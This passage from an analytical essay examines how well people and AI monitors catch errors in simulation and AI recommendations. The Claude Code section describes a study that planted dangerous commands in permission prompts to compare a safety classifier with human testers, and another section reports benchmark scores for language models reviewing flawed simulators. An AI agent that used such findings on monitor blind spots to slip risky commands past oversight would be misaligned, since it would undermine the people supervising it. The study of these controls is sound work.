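Defenders of simulation reply that this argument would discredit every forecast. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. If so, the lack of proof is no special reason to distrust a flood model, and people rightly rely on many theories they can't prove.

An official who rejects a simulation still relies on assumptions. A minister who says that a rent cap will stop landlords from building also has a model, but has not written it down, so nobody can rerun it with a different interest rate or find out which assumption most affects the prediction. Legislators who never saw a simulation might defer to an adviser's hunch instead.

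The most important part of the reply is that a model need only be good enough for a stated use. A map of the London Underground, for example, gets distances wrong but still helps passengers change trains. Accreditation already applies this standard, at least in principle. Rykiel (1996) notes that ecological modellers variously call validation essential, possible and impossible, which suggests that some of the dispute is about what the word means.

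Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this in their notes, where they ask who decides what is good enough and point out that an organisation can relax the standard until its model passes. A model may be adequate for showing that a waste store complies with a regulation even though the regulation itself is inadequate. This objection means that someone other than the model's owner should set the standard, before seeing the results, but it doesn't refute the idea of fitness for use.

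### Daily weather and a one-off policy

Weather forecasting is the strongest case against this view. A system that runs every six hours makes about 7,300 forecasts in five years, and the outcomes are soon known. If it rained on about 300 of the 1,000 occasions when the system gave a 30% chance, users can treat its next 30% forecast as a 30% chance of rain, even though the equations are imperfect. The record also shows how far ahead the forecasts are useful. Thompson and Smith say that a detailed forecast for a date a year away is less informative than the usual temperatures for that time of year. Such evidence could support a certificate that reads "useful for rain up to five days ahead" without anyone having to prove that the model is true.

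The levee falls between the two cases because the authority can score forecasts of the river's level every day but sees few dangerous storms. Twenty such storms without a flood would be unsurprising whether the risk per storm was 4% or 9%, since the chance of that happening would be 44% at the lower risk and 15% at the higher. A good daily record supports the river model in ordinary conditions but doesn't establish whether the risk is 4% or 9%.

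There is no such record for a one-off policy. If a simulation gives a national rent cap a 70% chance of lowering rents and rents then rise, the forecast may have been bad or merely unlucky. The minister's intuition is equally untested, but that doesn't make the 70% a reliable probability. A modelling team could build up a useful record across many different policies, but success in forecasting the effects of bus fares is little evidence that it can forecast rents.

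The reply still works for more modest uses. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating a crowd at a large event to find weak points in an evacuation plan. If simulated people get stuck at a locked gate, the organisers can check the real gate, so they don't need a certified model. But they can't conclude that the plan is safe if the simulation shows no problem. An official who approves a rent cap because 70% is more than half has no similar way to check that figure.

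## How often reviewers catch errors

People will keep approving recommendations whether or not anyone can certify the models behind them, so it matters how many wrong recommendations they stop. Everyday records rarely show this, but experimenters can plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. They can also count *false alarms*, which are correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

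The recent experiments used images, heart sounds, computer commands and tables of figures rather than simulations. Each case had a known right answer, so the experiments measure how well people check a machine's output when checking is possible.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code is a programming tool in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, the user must approve commands before they run. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users. In this mode a second program, a classifier, checks each command and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment.

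A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode's classifier had blocked all but six of the 143 commands that the testers stopped. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, instead of six.

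People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like habit setting in, although Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it randomized when each one saw the planted command.

Anthropic was justifying its own product, and parts of the study's design favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have hurt them. The planted commands were also openly dangerous, the kind the classifier was built to recognise. Most importantly, Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the tester study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions, but nobody has published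 how many of those blocks were mistakes.

These objections weaken the 89% figure more than the 13.6% figure. The testers were professionals who knew they were under evaluation, and most still approved a command they could have recognised as dangerous by reading it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode at random, so part of the gap may come from who used which mode. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

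Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, which set out the work before the model starts it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans because a plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, while permission requests can number in the hundreds per day and mostly concern routine commands. If so, an organisation would benefit more from asking people to approve a few things they understand than many things they don't.

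But these are override rates, not catch rates, and people also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

### Noticing that a system has begun to fail

The levee's silent gauge is a different kind of problem, because a system that used to work has stopped working properly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical staff notice this kind of failure. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They had read that the system was 96% accurate.

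The experimenters made the advice worse in steps. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they added a further clue by showing a picture of the sound from a different recording.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

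Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing* and hope it stops people from simply adopting the machine's view. But in the last block these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided answers were still about as accurate as at the start, so they were changing correct answers to match wrong advice. With only 24 people in each group, the gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

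After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the system had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

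Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no measurable difference to the results, but 11 people are too few to rule one out. Few participants had worked with digital heart recordings before, and none could examine a patient. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, a fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases should be easier to notice than the slow drift or single frozen input that a real organisation might face.

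Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers can better detect such failures because they can watch for shifts across many cases. A river authority could likewise watch its gauges for shifts.

### Effort, money and attitudes

A catch rate depends on both how well a reviewer can tell correct decisions from incorrect ones and how readily the reviewer objects. Someone who objects more often will catch more errors without being any better at spotting them, and will also raise more false alarms. An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two.

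Researchers gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. The workers had to accept each figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. This small extra effort made them flag fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. Polish job centres similarly required counsellors to type a justification for every change to a profile.

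Accountability may work in the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. The effect probably depends on what reviewers are held accountable for. Reviewers who must explain every refusal but no approvals have a reason to approve, whereas having to answer for missed errors gives them a reason to look for errors.

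Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference to their results. The bonus may have been too small and too hard to win, or the workers may already have been trying and unable to do better. A breakdown by type of error in the study's 2025 preprint supports the second explanation. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

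The same people's catch rates ranged from 31% to 82% within minutes, so a single catch rate means little without a description of the errors.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the workers answered the questions about attitudes, and the researchers could not assign scepticism at random.

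Organisations should not simply hire sceptics on the strength of this experiment, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured reviewers who objected. Suppose a more suspicious reviewer catches an extra 5% of the errors but also rejects an extra 5% of the correct figures. Accuracy rises by 0.7 percentage points if four in every seven figures are wrong, but falls by 4.9 points if only 1% are wrong.

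### Time to check, and the pull of the first answer

Defenders of human review can argue that people who click through prompts or spend a minute on a table haven't had a fair chance to catch errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave reviewers far more time in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban over several weeks. The freelancers saw a GPT-4 model's answer to each question, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

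The model was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the freelancers were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received a model-written list of points to check. They would have done about as well by agreeing with the model every time and doing no research.

Research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The rise was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including claims that had little to do with the answer. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. A levee officer who confirms the rain forecast and the dam's water level might feel surer of the 4%, although neither check concerns the soil.

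Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answer, and two others did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the spread suggests that people differ widely in how well they research an unfamiliar subject.

Paying participants for correct answers made little difference here either. The later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, and they scored 74% or 75%. In a separate study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an older model about four questions each. The participants were slightly less accurate than the model alone, at 71% against 75%. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve,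 and the researchers had not planned that comparison.

These participants were not experts, and the models date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining ones may be harder for a layperson to find. The freelancers probably lacked the necessary knowledge, which they could not gain in 20 minutes.

Time pressure can still do harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates and a time limit on half the images. Time pressure did not increase how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, but it made the resulting errors larger, because people in a hurry moved further towards the AI's estimate.

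### Experts on their own work

Many experiments on automation bias recruit online workers for tasks in which they have no stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suspected that this exaggerates the problem. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from an online marketplace for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them work they would not normally do.

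In all four studies that found no bias, experts did something close to their real job. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts on realistic tasks did show bias. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to check carefully. This remains a hypothesis, because the studies they compared also differed in other ways, such as task difficulty. It is consistent with the behavior of call screeners in Allegheny County, who were doing their own jobs and often resisted a faulty score.

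Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice led pathologists to overturn a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, and those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement relied on it less. The 7% leaves out cases in which the pathologist was wrong to begin with and the AI failed to correct the mistake, so it is not the share of AI errors that pathologists missed.

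How often reviewers catch errors may depend a good deal on their ability at the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants briefly saw an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

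The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed, and the cadets did so less often. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. This information made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may help, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't identify an aircraft has good reason to take advice, even if some of it turns out to be wrong. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Their education may have made them wary of automation, or it may only have taught them to recognise aircraft.

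Schlicker's participants are a difficult case for Ziadeh and Knoche because most were doctors doing a medical task. But few had much practice with recorded heart sounds, so they were not quite experts doing their own work. A duty officer may similarly have long experience with rivers but little experience judging simulations of them.

### Rare errors and planted ones

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a working system would. In Beck's experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Half the advice across all 40 recordings was wrong in Schlicker's, and a quarter of the answers were wrong in Recchia's. Only Anthropic's testers faced one error in a long run of ordinary requests, and they had the lowest catch rate. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap in catch rates to how rare the errors were.

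Kahn and colleagues cite similar earlier research by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that improving a system can lead the people who check it to catch a smaller share of its errors. The number of errors they miss may still fall, because the system makes fewer.

Practitioners expect reviewers to have serious trouble catching rare errors. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, says "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests that companies occasionally plant errors in AI output, count how many the reviewers find and share the results anonymously with the team. He also recommends rotating reviewers and asking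 them how confident they are before and after each check, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign.

In Anthropic's study, the experimenters planted errors safely by changing only what the tester saw, so approval had no consequences. It is less clear whether planted errors keep people alert. In Beck's experiment, half the workers began with three wrong figures in a row and the others with three correct ones. Both groups then did about equally well on the remaining tables. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because errors were common in the later tables, and a bank clerk who sees one error a month might react differently.

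If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, adding 100 planted errors means reviewers meet an error about once in every 50 cases instead of once in every 100. But the extra cases take time to review, and reviewers still raise false alarms as before.

The measured catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. An organisation that planted only wrong digits might measure a rate of 82% and conclude that its reviewers were reliable, even though they would miss more than two-thirds of the errors that require knowing the rules. For the levee, a mistyped rainfall figure would be much easier to catch than a plausible soil reading that is six days old.

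### Whether a reviewer improves on the machine

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, which can do as much harm as approving wrong ones. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

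The same group has since built a version that updates automatically. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reported a gain of 0.53 over people alone, from 1,955 results, and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two, from 171 results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the 2024 experiments mostly tested older classifiers, whereas the newer evidence includes generative AI. The loss has therefore persisted with newer systems.

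Results differed widely between the experiments behind these averages. Recchia and colleagues summarise the 2024 findings as showing that combining people with AI reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were better. This is discouraging for human approval, because organisations tend to automate a decision when they think the machine will do it better.

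In Schlicker's first block, the AI was right on nine of ten recordings, but the participants who used its advice were right on only 81%. To score that low, they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct advice, depending on how often they caught the one error.

In the notation of the earlier equation, where *p* is the share of wrong recommendations, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects, a reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

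*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

When 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer prevents more mistakes than they cause only if their catch rate is more than 99 times their false-alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, for example, causes more mistakes than they prevent if they reject more than about 0.4% of the correct recommendations.

Defenders of human review can fairly object that the count treats all mistakes as equal. Leaving people in a town that floods is much worse than evacuating one that stays dry. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the same reviewer is worth having until the false-alarm rate reaches about 40%. The meta-analyses mostly measure average performance, so they can't show whether people are good at stopping rare disasters. People did badly in Anthropic's experiment, which comes closer to testing this.

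### What remains of 100 errors

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions based on a system's recommendations, and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. The table applies the measured catch rates to these 100 errors. The rates come from different people and tasks, so the table shows how much the catch rate matters but cannot be used to predict a particular officer's performance.

| Reviewer and type of error | Catch rate | Errors left out of 100 |
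|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | about 5% | 95 |
| All testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 86 |
| Online workers, errors that required the rules (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | 69 |
| Medical staff and students, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 58% | 42 |
| Online workers, wrong digits (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | 18 |
| Auto mode alone (Anthropic) | 89% | 11 |
| Auto mode and testers together (Anthropic) | 89.6% | 10 |

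The 58% looks better here than it should because it leaves out the correct recommendations that reviewers reject. If those participants also rejected between 10% and 21% of correct recommendations, as in their first block, they would turn down roughly 950 to 2,050 of the 9,900 correct ones to stop 58 wrong ones. The organisation would then need another way to decide all the rejected cases.

Reviewing 10,000 decisions at five minutes each takes 833 hours. A reviewer with the testers' average catch rate would stop about 14 errors in that time, or one every 61 hours. Raising the catch rate to 58% would cut this to about one every 14 hours, not counting time spent on false alarms.

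The organisation could instead spend some of those hours improving the system. If its engineers halved the error rate to 0.5%, reviewers would receive 50 fewer wrong recommendations. With a catch rate of 13.6%, about 43 errors would get through instead of 86. To achieve the same result without improving the system, reviewers would have to catch 57% of the errors, more than four times the testers' rate.

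## Why a simulated world is harder to check than a single answer

The experiments on catch rates used cases with known answers. The levee case has no known answer, so the duty officer can only judge how the system arrived at 4%. There are several reasons to expect this to be harder than judging an answer directly. The evidence for them ranges from a mathematical proof to a few experiments on loosely related tasks.

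### Too many steps to follow

A simulation contains far more steps than anyone can follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything in the process that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes knowing all of this impossible. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque.

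If the levee system simulates three days in quarter-hour steps, its 100,000 runs contain 28.8 million steps. Someone who checked one step per second without stopping would need 11 months, and each step consists of many calculations.

Scientists already divide up work that no one person fully understands, but Humphreys argues that most simulations are too fast and complex for even a group to reproduce or understand in practice. Simulations of many interacting agents are even harder to understand, because some of their large-scale patterns appear only when the program runs.

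In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can have good reason to believe a simulation's result even though they can't follow the steps that produced it. In their view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes another good cup more likely.

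Durán and Formanek describe four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. The first is verification and validation, which they consider strong. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. The third is the record of past successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

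Each ground for trusting a simulation needs support too. For example, a simulation of where people choose to live can't be trusted if its random-number generator doesn't produce random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* considers their theory from the perspective of the people responsible for a system's use. These people can't simply assume the results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

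The reply is convincing about simulations in general, but the duty officer has to approve a particular result. A river model that is right in 99 storms out of 100 is reliable, but it could still be wrong tonight. Robustness analysis wouldn't help if every model used the same outdated soil reading. However, the verification Durán and Formanek describe includes checking the input data for a particular run. By that standard, someone should check tonight's readings tonight, by going through a list of inputs and their dates rather than 28.8 million steps.

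It is well established that people can't follow the computations inside a simulation, but this doesn't explain why a simulation would be harder to check than a single unexplained answer from a computer. A bank officer can't follow the steps inside a learned model that produces one credit score either.

### Picking the best of many simulated actions

The levee system chose its schedule because the simulated result looked good, which is a reason to trust that result less. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high by the same amount.

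Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is truly best. Its true value is at most as high. The error in the winner's estimate (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's estimate is on average either too high or exactly right.

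The effect grows with the number of options the system tries. Suppose all the options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.9 with 10,000.

In the levee case, the schedule with the lowest estimated risk looks best. Suppose all 100 schedules really carry a 6% risk of overtopping, and the model's error for each has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The schedule that looks safest will show a risk of about 3.5%, so the system will advise people to stay at home when the real risk is 6%. Rerunning the model on fresh storms would give about 3.5% again, because that removes only the luck of which storms were sampled and leaves the model's error in place.

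Real options usually differ in value, which reduces the effect. In an example with three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment was 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the options are equal, and the winner was the best option 73% of the time.

That 0.54 was originally reported as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after Tim Nieman, of Geomatrix Consultants, pointed out an error in their simulation. The wrong figures are close to those produced by comparing the winner's estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the winner's own true value. If all the options are equal, the two comparisons give the same answer, so the faulty simulation correctly returned 0.85 in that case, and testing only this simplest case would not have revealed the error. The paper's general conclusion still held,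 but the disappointment was larger than first reported.

The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. If three-quarters of the variance in the model's errors is common to all 100 schedules, the winner looks only about 1.25 standard deviations too good. The silent gauge causes such a shared error, because soil recorded as drier than it is makes every schedule look safer. This may hardly affect which schedule wins, but it can still reverse the decision about evacuation, because it lowers every result and the authority also compares the winner with a fixed threshold of 5%.

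Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically and combining them with what people believed about the options beforehand. Suppose past experience suggests that risk averages 6% across schedules, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, its estimate should get a weight of 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 20%. A reported risk of 3.5% then becomes 0.2 × 3.5% + 0.8 × 6%, or 5.5%, so the authority should evacuate the town.

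Ben-Haim asks where those prior probabilities should come from. As an alternative, he considers choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still be good enough. A schedule with a reported risk of 3.5% and a typical error of one percentage point reaches the 5% threshold if the error is 1.5 times its usual size. One with a reported risk of 4% and a typical error of half a point reaches it only if the error is twice its usual size, so it is the safer choice despite the higher estimate. This method needs no prior, but someone still has to know the typical errors.

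The proof is secure, but the size of the effect in practice is much less certain. The projects that organisations select do tend to turn out worse than forecast, but overoptimistic forecasting could also explain this. The curse applies to any choice among uncertain estimates, simulated or not. Simulation makes it worse mainly by making options easier to try. A planning staff that used to compare three plans by hand can now compare hundreds, and the officer who approves the winner may not be able to tell from its file how many others it beat.

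### Watching an outcome and believing it

A simulation can present its result as a story or a film, which people may find more convincing than they should. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning it. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

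Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn tested computer animation on mock jurors in 1997. The jurors had to decide whether a man who fell from a building had slipped or jumped, and the distance between the building and his body was evidence for one or the other. Jurors who saw a neutral animation of the fall followed the physical evidence more closely than jurors who only heard testimony. But when each side showed an animation of its own theory, jurors more often reached conclusions that contradicted the physical evidence.

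In 2006, Neal Roese and colleagues compared animations of traffic accidents with written descriptions and diagrams. Animation more than doubled hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. But the bias reversed shortly before a collision, when people who watched the animation without knowing the outcome rated a crash as more likely than people who knew it had happened. Watching events move towards an outcome seems to make it feel inevitable to viewers who, like someone approving a plan, don't know what will happen.

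Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John called misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism." People may prefer a realistic display even when a simpler one would serve them better. A developer who chose Vista over Epona because its footage looked better would be making this mistake.

None of this work tested people who approve recommendations based on simulations. Kassin and Dunn's jurors also had physical evidence to compare with the animation, and a commander watching a simulated battle may not. Vividness is therefore a plausible concern for wargames and driving footage, but it applies less to the levee officer, who sees a percentage.

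### Three inputs out of 940

A reviewer checking a simulation's assumptions needs to know which ones most affect the result. In CovidSim, the epidemic model from Imperial College London that influenced British policy in 2020, a few inputs largely determined the predicted number of deaths.

CovidSim began as a model for pandemic influenza. It places simulated people across a map according to population density, and they meet others at home, school, university and work. Users can switch on measures such as closing schools, isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households or reducing contact across the whole population. In March 2020, ministers and their advisers received the results in Report 9, which compared the deaths and hospital demand expected under different combinations of measures. Report 9 also contained the forecast of 510,000 deaths that Saltelli and colleagues criticised,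 and it helped turn the British government towards suppressing the virus.

Critics questioned the code behind Report 9. The original program reproduces the report's figures exactly in Microsoft's Azure cloud, although an attempt on a Linux machine failed. Exact reproduction shows that the figures came from the program, but not that the inputs were right, just as rerunning the levee system with the same soil reading wouldn't show that the reading was right.

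CovidSim has 940 inputs. A search among the 60 that looked most relevant narrowed them down to 19 with a substantial effect on the result, and three of these mattered most:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious,
- how far social distancing reduces contact between people, and
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate.

Three of the simulation's 940 inputs explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and about two-thirds in another. A reviewer who examined 20 inputs at random would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three.

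In the stricter scenario, schools close and distancing begins when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases passes 60, and both measures end when it falls below 15. Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths under this strategy. Across 3,000 runs that varied the 19 inputs within plausible ranges, the average number of deaths was almost twice that of a single run with standard settings, and a few runs produced five or six times the Report 9 figure. The predictions spread about three times as widely as the inputs, relative to their averages.

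In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard settings reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the same model can reach that number in less than 200 days. A minister who saw only the single run might reasonably think there was plenty of time to adjust the policy.

These results depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, some of which were judgements. The Imperial team also helped select which inputs to vary, and nobody varied the other 880, although many of those, such as the ones for vaccination, were irrelevant at the time. Varying the inputs also did not account for all of the model's error. The real death toll was higher than the model predicted in the stricter scenario, and even the varied runs did not match it well in either scenario, partly because the simulated epidemic took off too late.

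Better inputs might not have changed the decision. Report 9 mainly argued that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It did not claim to predict deaths over the following months. A strategy that leads to 17,000 deaths instead of 8,700 can still be far better than doing nothing.

### Telling whether a flaw matters

Every simulator leaves things out, so before rejecting a recommendation because of a flaw, the reviewer has to judge whether correcting the flaw would change the decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make this judgment.

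The models had to choose among four designs for part of a computer system that runs language models, such as the rule for assigning each request to a machine. They could consult a simulator in which the researchers had altered one calculation. In one case, the altered simulator assumed that data transfers between processors used separate links, when they shared one.

The researchers then found pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator recommended the same design. The unaltered simulator also recommended that design for one workload, but recommended a different one for the other. Both cases in a pair contained the same flaw, so a model that always followed the recommendation, or always rejected it, could get at most one of them right.

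Thirteen models each attempted 29 such pairs three times. The table gives the results for six of the models and for the rule of always following the recommendation.

| Model | Correct when the recommendation was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% |
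| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| Always follow | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Almost all the models did nearly perfectly with the unaltered simulator, so the designs were not too hard for them to compare. Most did poorly when they had to decide whether a flaw mattered. GPT-6 Astra solved both cases in a pair in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65, but every other model did so in fewer than half.

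Across all 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly described the flaw still chose the wrong design. Some kept the faulty recommendation, and others rejected a sound one because the simulator behind it was imperfect.

Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the description of the real system, with mixed results. The model identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It correctly judged 59 of the 87 wrong recommendations, up from 34, but its score on the sound ones fell from 76 to 60. Most of the change came from the model objecting more readily, as the sceptical workers who checked emissions figures did, although the instruction may have been a hint that something was wrong.

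Models did better with a more specific question. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked them to consider whether the flaw affected all the designs equally or only some of them, and whether it could overturn the winner's advantage. The models solved both cases in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 under the standard review. The question makes sense because an error that adds the same amount to every option doesn't change their order. For the levee, the question would also have to cover whether the error could move the result across the 5% threshold.

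Extra evidence sometimes made AI models worse at checking recommendations. When GPT-5.6 Sol could read the simulator's code and settings but not its results, it was right in 48% of the cases where the recommendation was wrong. Adding a detailed log of the simulated run reduced its accuracy on those cases to 10%. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell only from 93% to 85%. The researchers tested only these two models, so the result is a reason to be cautious about giving reviewers long simulation logs, but not proof that logs mislead people.

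SIRIS has other limits as a guide to human approval. It tests software on one technical subject, and it uses the unaltered simulator to define the right answer, though that simulator is also imperfect. Hwang and colleagues chose flaws that a careful reader could find by comparing the code with the description. They excluded bad input data, so their test includes nothing like the silent gauge.

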